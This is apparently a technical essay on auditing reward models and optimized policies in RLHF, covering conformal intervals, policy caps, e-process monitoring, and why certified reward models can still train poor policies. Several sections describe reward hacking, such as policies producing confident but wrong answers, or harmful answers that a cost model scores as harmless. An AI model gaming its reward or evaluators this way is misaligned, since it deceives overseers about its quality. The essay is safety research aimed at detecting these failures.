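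Their experiments are a good guide to the effects of strong optimization. They sampled proteins with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\mu(x))$, where $\mu$ is the model's prediction. This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\lambda = 1/\tau$ and a uniform base policy. For the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, coverage stayed very close to 90% at every $\lambda$ from 1 to 7, but some intervals had to be infinitely wide to maintain it. Almost none were infinitely wide up to $\lambda = 4$, but more than 17% were at $\lambda = 7$.

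On another task, designing proteins that fluoresce red, the predicted brightness kept rising with $\lambda$, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop increasing it. But above $\lambda = 2$, the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of an existing protein less and less often.

Developers often repeat the cycle, collecting labels on the latest policy's answers and training again. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove coverage for data that depend on each other in any way, provided the joint density $f$ exists. The weight of case $i$ is the probability that it came last, given the unordered set of cases:

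$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{orders ending in } i} f}{\sum_{\text{all orders}} f}$$

Twenty cases can be ordered in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, and the auditor would also have to know $f$. The paper therefore derives practical versions for repeated rounds in which the developer knows how the cases in each round were chosen. In simulated protein design and in tasks where a model chose its own training data, these versions kept their coverage when earlier methods did not.

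All these methods give valid intervals for a policy chosen in advance. If the developer computes intervals for ten policies and deploys the one that looks safest, the choice depends on the calibration labels and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Capping how far the policy moves

*Conformal Policy Control*, the paper by Prinster and colleagues that also studies non-monotone losses, makes this choice part of the calibration. The developer needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is already at most $\alpha$, labelled answers from it, and an optimized policy $\pi_1$. The method limits how much more likely an answer can become:

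$$\pi^{(c)}(y\mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(y\mid x),\ c\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

A very small cap $c$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with the smallest cap on a grid.
2. Weight each labelled answer by its density ratio under the capped policy, and add one imaginary answer with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, $B$.
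3. If the weighted average loss is at most $\alpha$, move to the next cap. Otherwise stop and keep the last cap that passed.
4. To answer a prompt, draw from the optimized policy and keep the answer with probability $\min(1, c\,\pi_0/\pi_1)$. If it is rejected, draw again.

Suppose 1% of the safe policy's answers are overrated and 60% of the optimised policy's are. If the probability ratio between the two policies is capped at 2, overrated answers make up $0.02/(0.02+0.40)$, or 4.8%, of the output. The system keeps one in 30 of the optimised policy's overrated answers and all of its other answers, so it needs 2.4 draws on average for each answer it keeps. With a cap of 5, the overrated share is 11%. This is 11 times the safe policy's share, rather than 5 times, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

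The guarantee is marginal:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in the chosen cap when one labelled case replaces another. With $\alpha = 10\%$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the resulting bound is 11.8%. The proof only needs the policy to change smoothly with the cap, which this way of capping ensures. The loss itself may jump, so the method suits ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

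The imaginary answer protects against errors that are missing from the sample because it is too small. With 500 labelled answers and a 5% target, it limits the largest weight to about 26, even if all 500 are acceptable.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three regression datasets, where a model chose its own training cases and some choices were forbidden. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target, and the final model was sometimes more accurate than without the cap. In another test, a small language model improved sequences over several rounds in a simulation of molecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Caps above 60% slightly improved the results, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts. A health company would consider such caps very loose, but tighter ones reduced performance.

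The theorem assumes exact weights, but these are impossible to compute over many rounds, so the experiments treat all earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. On a real assistant, the prompts must also keep coming from the same distribution. For long answers, the ratios vary as much as they do in ordinary reweighting, so I expect the method to choose a cap close to the safe policy.

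### Recalibrating during training

Throughout training, Pan and colleagues' Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling uses intervals calibrated on the original answers. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates the intervals as the policy changes. It builds on GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare.

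A language model judges each answer and summarizes it as a *judgement state*, which has only a few possible values. A scorer turns the state into a reward between 0 and 1, and the misfits come from a labelled sample. At each training step, a classifier estimates density ratios by comparing the states of fresh answers with those of the original answers. Weighted conformal prediction then uses these ratios to turn each reward into an interval.

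When the policy learns from a comparison of two answers with midpoints $c_i$ and $c_j$ and half-widths $h_i$ and $h_j$, uncertain comparisons count less:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\ne i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers and $\lambda$ sets how strongly interval width matters. A positive $A_i$ makes an answer more likely. In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The first has a wide interval, and the second is actually the best. Judged by midpoints alone, the second answer is just below average, so training would make it less likely. Giving less weight to the comparison with the uncertain first answer makes the second answer's $A_i$ positive.

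Working with a few states keeps the weights stable, which solves the problem with long answers, but the method assumes that the distribution of the true reward within each state stays roughly the same throughout training. Optimization can break this assumption. Suppose 80% of answers in the state "clear steps, confident conclusion" are correct at first. If the policy learns to write clear and confident answers to problems it can't solve, that share might fall to 50%. The classifier would detect that the state had become more common, but not that a smaller share of its answers were correct.

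The calibration labels also influence the policy from the first update on, because they determine the intervals it learns from. This is feedback covariate shift, so the theorem for ordinary covariate shift no longer applies exactly, even if the estimated ratios are perfect.

Lee and colleagues report that their method had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared that learn from partly labelled data. It improved on the strongest competitor by a relative 5.2% on familiar kinds of problems and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. These results support using the method to train policies, but they don't establish that the intervals cover the true reward at the end of training.

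### Fresh labels from the final policy

The simplest and most reliable remedy is for the developer to freeze the policy and the auditor to test it on new prompts. The system answers them exactly as it would for users, and nurses label the answers. If the system uses best-of-16, the nurses label the answers it selects. The new cases are independent draws from the distribution the certificate describes, so the ordinary binomial bounds apply without density ratios or assumptions about how the policy was produced.

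With labels on the optimised policy's answers, the auditor can also certify an upper bound on the share that are unacceptable, which is more useful than a bound on the reward model's errors. To certify the reward model on these answers as well, the auditor needs labelled pairs of them. Those pairs may be harder for the reward model to rank correctly than the original ones, because training has made all the answers score highly.

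Every new version of the policy needs its own labels. If the company wants 95% confidence that all its certificates are correct, however many versions it releases, it can give the $j$-th release a share of $\delta = 5\%$ proportional to $1/j^2$. The shares are then 3.04%, 0.76%, 0.34% and so on, adding up to 5%. To certify a failure rate of at most 5% when the audit finds no failures, the first release needs 69 labelled answers, the second 96 and the tenth 158. The company should count failed audits too, since otherwise it could keep retraining until a bad policy passed by luck.

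### Monitoring a policy that keeps changing

Some companies update their policies every week or after every batch of answers, so no version lasts long enough for a separate audit. They need a test that stays valid no matter how often they check the results.

The gambler's wealth in the betting bounds is an *e-process*, which provides such a test. If the hypothesis the gambler bets against is true, their expected wealth is at most 1 whenever they stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that their wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped as soon as they reached $1/\delta$ would have an expected wealth above 1.

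To monitor a certificate with a 5% limit, the company can bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is still at most 5%, and raise an alarm if a starting dollar grows to $20. False alarms are rare with this threshold. If the true rate rises to 10%, the best bet for that rate takes about 145 labels on average to raise the alarm. If it rises only to 6%, the best bet takes about 3,000, so a small increase can go unnoticed for a long time.

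Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use e-processes the other way round, to decide which answers a changing policy may release. Each answer has an uncertainty score, and the system releases it if the score is at most a threshold $q$. For every threshold on a grid, a gambler bets against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. Whenever an answer would pass the threshold, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

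$$1 - \lambda\,(\text{failure} - \alpha)$$

Failure is 1 if a verifier rejects the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the gambler's stake. A threshold is certified once its gambler has won enough. The system uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until one is certified.

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 15 thresholds, the basic version requires each gambler to turn one dollar into 600. At the largest bet allowed, this takes 247 answers without a failure. Each failure halves the gambler's wealth, and recovering takes about 27 more successes. The method's own betting rule bets much more cautiously at this limit and would take about 2,300 answers without a failure. Khosravi and Huo therefore start the gamblers on a separate set of labelled answers before deployment.

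The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the failure rate among released answers stays close to $\alpha$ at every moment. The permitted excess over $\alpha$ shrinks with the square root of the number of answers released, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't by itself provide a number for a certificate.

The theorem also assumes that:

- the company fixes the policy and the score before it sees each verdict;
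- failures become more common as the threshold loosens;
- a threshold that has become safe doesn't become unsafe again before the next scheduled reset, apart from a limited drift that is added to the bound.

The last assumption matters most for an optimized policy. A gambler's win is evidence that the threshold was safe at some point, but a later update could have made it unsafe. The version for changing policies therefore cancels all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, with declining shares of $\delta$, as for successive releases. Recertifying the thresholds takes about 100 to 400 rounds, during which the system may release nothing.

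Khosravi and Huo ran three sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Streams of answers | Streams that broke the limit | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks, including medicine, law and finance | 480 | 0 | 53% on average at the main settings |
| Five policies updated during the run | 100 | 0 | At least half in every run |
| Sixteen deliberately difficult orderings | 160 | 0 | None at all in 9 of the 16 |

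On the medical exam questions among the eight benchmarks, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. With a 20% limit, the method released 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong.

The abstract states that the method never withholds every answer, even on the difficult orderings, but the results contradict this. Withholding every answer is the safe response when no threshold can be certified, so it isn't a failure of the guarantee. However, the system released nothing in more than half the cases, which makes its perfect record less impressive.

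The evidence from updated policies is also more limited than the number of streams (100) suggests. It comes from five live runs with 10,300 rounds in total. Khosravi and Huo extended these runs by replaying the answers in shuffled order. Shuffling mixes early and late answers, so it probably removes some of the drift that the updates caused.

The verifier in all the main experiments was a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer. The health company would need nurses instead, and they can't judge every answer. Khosravi and Huo show that the guarantee still holds if the verifier checks a random fraction of answers, though certification may take up to ten times as many rounds if one answer in ten is checked. The reward model can't replace the nurses, because the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

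### Which policy and which period

A certificate is easy to misread if it names only the reward model, because each method covers a different policy for a different length of time:

| Basis of the certificate | Policy it covers | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers from the base policy | The base policy | While the prompts, labelling and settings stay the same |
| The same, converted by $1-(1-p)^N$ | Any selection from at most $N$ answers by that base policy | The same |
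| Weighted conformal prediction | One new policy, chosen without the calibration labels | Until the policy or the prompts change |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | The capped policy, not the optimized one | The round for which the developer set the cap |
| *Range-GRPO* | The policy at one training step, if its assumptions hold | That step only |
| Fresh labels | The frozen policy that produced the answers | Until the policy, prompts or settings change |
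| *Conformal Selective Acting* | The sequence of updated policies, for released answers only | From the start of monitoring, while its assumptions hold |

The three conformal methods in the middle rows give only marginal guarantees. For the health company, a certificate based on fresh labels might read: "With 95% confidence, nurses would reject at most 5% of the answers that version 7 selects from 16 candidates, for prompts like those in the June log." If the company raises the number of candidates to 64 in July, it needs a new certificate, even though the reward model and the policy's weights have not changed.

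## Why a certified reward model can still train a poor policy

A valid certificate bounds how often the reward model misorders two answers, but users see only the trained policy's answers. *Regret*, the usual measure of a policy's shortfall, is the true reward the policy loses compared with the best available policy, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A low pairwise error rate doesn't guarantee low regret, because some errors affect training far more than others.

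### Two reward models with the same error rate

Suppose a policy can give 100 different answers to a question, all equally likely at first, and nurses could rank them from best to worst. One reward model ranks the best 85 correctly but jumbles the worst 15. Another puts the worst answer at the top and ranks the other 99 correctly. Each model puts 99 of the 4,950 pairs in the wrong order, so both have a pairwise error of exactly 2%. If an audit of 1,000 pairs finds 20 errors for each, both get the same upper bound of 2.9%.

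In best-of-16 sampling, the first reward model nearly always picks the best of the answers. The second picks the worst possible answer whenever it is among the 16, which happens 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would move a policy trained on the first reward model towards the best answer and one trained on the second towards the worst.

Weighting errors by severity helps only somewhat. If each error is weighted by the difference in rank between the two answers, the losses are about 0.1% and 1.0%. The second loss is still small because few pairs include the worst answer.

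### Low average error and high regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, cite a paper by Fluri and colleagues with the subtitle "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A short construction shows why this is true. Let the true reward $r^*$ and the score $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the distribution of the labelled answers. Suppose some policy gives only terrible answers, and these have a total probability of $p$ under $D$. Take a reward model that is exactly right on all other answers, which score below 1, but gives the terrible ones a score of 1. Then:

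$$\mathbb{E}_D\,|r-r^*| \le p$$

A reward model can have a small average error on the labelled data and still give its highest scores to terrible answers, provided those answers are rare enough in the data. The policy with the highest average score then gives only terrible answers. If training can reach those answers, the regret can be close to its maximum, however small an average error the auditor certifies.

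The construction fails if every answer is common enough. If each has a probability of at least $m$ under $D$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any single answer is at most $\varepsilon/m$. The answer that the reward model scores highest is then at most $2\varepsilon/m$ worse than the best one. With 100 equally likely answers and an average error of 0.001, this gap is at most 0.2. But a policy that chooses between two words at each of 300 points can write $2^{300}$ answers, so $m$ is at most $2^{-300}$ and the bound is useless.

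With a KL penalty, the terrible answers need a large enough lead in score to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's ordinary answers have a true reward and a score of 0.5, while one answer in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 but scores 1. The average error is only 0.0001. With a penalty strength $\tau$ of 0.05, the optimal policy gives worthless answers 69% of the time, and its average true reward falls to 0.16. With $\tau = 0.1$, it gives them 1.5% of the time. A strong enough penalty prevents the failure, but the developer can't tell from the average error how strong it has to be.

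Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that depends on both the reward model and the policy's movement. Rescale the score and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there. For a new policy $\pi$ that gives only answers the starting policy could give:

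$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \ge \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The bound comes from splitting the true reward into a multiple of the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score. Training raises the first part, but in the worst case the remainder falls as far as the change in policy allows.

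If the rewards and scores for a prompt are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a pairwise error of about 14%, and the theorem guarantees that best-of-16 improves the true reward by at least 0.70 standard deviations. For best-of-64, the lower bound is about −0.1, so the theorem doesn't rule out worse answers. It also doesn't cover answers the starting policy never gives, since they don't affect the correlation. An auditor would have to bound the correlation with a true reward that nobody observes, so the theorem is more useful for designing training methods than for certification.

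### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can be a poor teacher without making any errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores of a policy's typical answers are:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make an answer more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score about the same, each update barely changes their probabilities, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

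The first theorem in the paper shows that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce the improvement and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it much faster. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others, and the order of the rest hardly matters. The third theorem shows that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. The second and third theorems assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

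Razin and colleagues also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and built a sixth that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. After rescaling all scores for a fair comparison, they found that the sixth had a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one epoch (one pass over the training prompts), the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These results show that the problem also occurs outside the simplified theory, but six reward models, one of them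 built to demonstrate it, can't establish how common it is.

An auditor can check reward variance without human labels by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting policy and scoring them with the reward model. But high variance alone doesn't guarantee a better policy. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

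A reward model's errors can speed up training or stall it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies an example with one excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely than the excellent one at the start, training on the true rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer and then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 leads the policy to the excellent answer sooner. Giving a bad answer a middling score can cause the same kind of stall, even though that score is too low for the policy to settle on the bad answer in the end.

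They also prove that errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives have little effect if training stops by a fixed time. The probability that counts as "rare" shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Such errors mattered in the earlier examples because the policy there was fully optimized. A short run may never find the one answer in 10,000 that a fully optimized policy would give most of the time.

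### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

In theory, accuracy can be a bad guide to policy quality, but it takes experiments to measure how bad it is in practice. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then compared accuracy on RewardBench with how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy gradient method), which they ran without a KL penalty. Policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy could still differ considerably.

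How informative accuracy was also depended on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, it was most informative when each pair matched one of the best available answers with a middling one. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Like the example of the misplaced worst answer, this suggests that the top of the ranking matters more the harder a developer optimizes. However, random label flips probably spread errors more evenly than real preference data does, because many annotators may share a bias.

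The larger comparison by Malik and colleagues found a stronger relationship for best-of-N. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests, and the average results had a correlation of 0.87 with *RewardBench 2* scores. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests:

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy's score after PPO |
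|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five with a different starting model or different training prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-N, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for a reward model that scored 49.8. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, mostly because the five mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and weak PPO results. Within the matched group, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy.

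Work from 2026 has mostly found weak correlations between reward model accuracy and policy performance. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They devised a version of accuracy that ignores misrankings when the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training won't favour that answer anyway. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, higher than those for the two benchmarks it was compared with. These coefficients are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

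*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with later policy quality on three benchmarks. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on one of them. But the accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would make accuracy a weak predictor in almost any study.

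Good best-of-N results don't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but policies trained with PPO on two of them quickly got worse. That experiment used a reward model in place of human judgement, as did those by Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues, so the true correlations with human judgement could be higher or lower.

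### Accuracy as a screen

Despite these weak correlations, a very inaccurate reward model is still a bad choice. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, training with the weakest reward model lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. They conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Their results support using benchmark accuracy to reject reward models, but not to choose among those that pass.

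Accuracy matters more in long training runs. Razin and colleagues found that inaccurate reward models with high variance could produce higher true reward than more accurate ones for the first few epochs, but the true reward then levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy, which leaves less opportunity for the failures described above.

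For best-of-N with a small N, the certificate even has a direct meaning. If the audited pairs are independent answers from the policy itself, the pairwise error is exactly the chance that best-of-2 returns the worse answer. For larger N, the system can miss the best answer only if the reward model misorders at least one pair, so:

$$P(\text{selected answer is not the best}) \le \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,e$$

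With a certified error $e$ of 2.9%, this bound is 17% for best-of-4. For best-of-16 it exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

### Equal error rates and unequal answers

Groups can also have the same error rate but different outcomes. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers are excellent and 5% are unacceptable, in both English and Spanish. The reward model's only error in English is to score the excellent answers below everything else, and its only error in Spanish is to score the unacceptable answers above everything else. In each language, it misorders a pair when exactly one of the two answers belongs to the misplaced 5%, which has probability $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%.

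| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise error | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Unacceptable answers before selection | 5% | 5% |
| Unacceptable answers after best-of-16 | almost 0% | 56% |

English-speaking patients miss some excellent answers, but Spanish-speaking patients get an unacceptable answer more than half the time. Comparing pairwise errors would not reveal this difference, however many labels were collected, because the two groups have the same pairwise error.

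A policy can treat groups unequally even when the reward model makes no errors. Suppose the initial policy is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer in both English and Spanish, and the reward model always scores good answers higher, by $3\tau$ in English and by $\tau$ in Spanish. Under the optimal KL-penalized policy for each language, 95% of English answers are good, but only 73% of Spanish ones. This is the group version of low reward variance, because the smaller score gap in Spanish shifts the policy less toward good answers.

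A company that promises equal treatment therefore has to compare the policy's answers across groups, using human judgments of those answers. The group bounds on the reward model can still help find problems before training, when they are easier to fix.

### Guarantees about a learned cost model

Some methods state their guarantee for the policy itself, which seems to close the gap. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduce one called HC-RLHF. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model*, trained on human comparisons of which answer is more harmful. The developer splits the prompts into two parts. On the first, the developer trains a policy to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit $\kappa$. On the second, the policy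 writes new answers, the cost model scores them, and the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no policy. The guarantee is:

$$P\big(\text{the method returns a policy with } \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] > \kappa\big) \le \delta$$

The test uses answers from the final policy, so it needs no density ratios. The main version uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. Hoeffding's bound avoids this assumption but requires costs to lie within a fixed range. Both versions require future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

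But $c$ is the cost model's score, and no human judges the answers in the safety test. Let $h$ be 1 if an answer is actually harmful and 0 otherwise, and suppose the costs are on the same scale. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[h-c]$$

HC-RLHF bounds only the first term. The second term is the cost model's average error on the final policy's answers. Training may well have increased this error, because a policy can lower its cost score by producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless.

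The limit has no fixed meaning either, because comparisons determine costs, like reward scores, only up to an added constant. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, added terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a different constant could make a policy that passes at a limit of zero fail.

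In 30 trials with $\delta = 10\%$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. The trials used the same cost model to check the limit, so they test the statistical guarantee but not whether the cost model measures harm accurately. In a more independent check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF answer less harmful than the Safe RLHF answer in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Chance could explain this difference, but only barely.

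A policy with an acceptable average cost can also give occasional answers that are very harmful. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the policy meets a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every quantile, from its safest answers to its most harmful. The constraint used in the paper adds up the improvements over all quantiles but leaves out any quantile that gets worse, so a policy could satisfy it while its worst 1% of answers became more harmful. The method also relies on a learned cost model.

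To bound the rate of actual harm, the auditor needs human labels on the final policy's answers. Suppose the cost model flags 40 of 4,000 answers as harmful, and nurses review a random 300 of the policy's answers and find none that are harmful but unflagged. With 97.5% confidence for each bound, at most 1.4% of answers are flagged and at most 1.2% are harmful but unflagged, so at most 2.6% are harmful with 95% confidence. The auditor could also ignore the cost model and count all the harmful answers among the 300. If the nurses found three, the exact binomial bound would also be about 2.6%.
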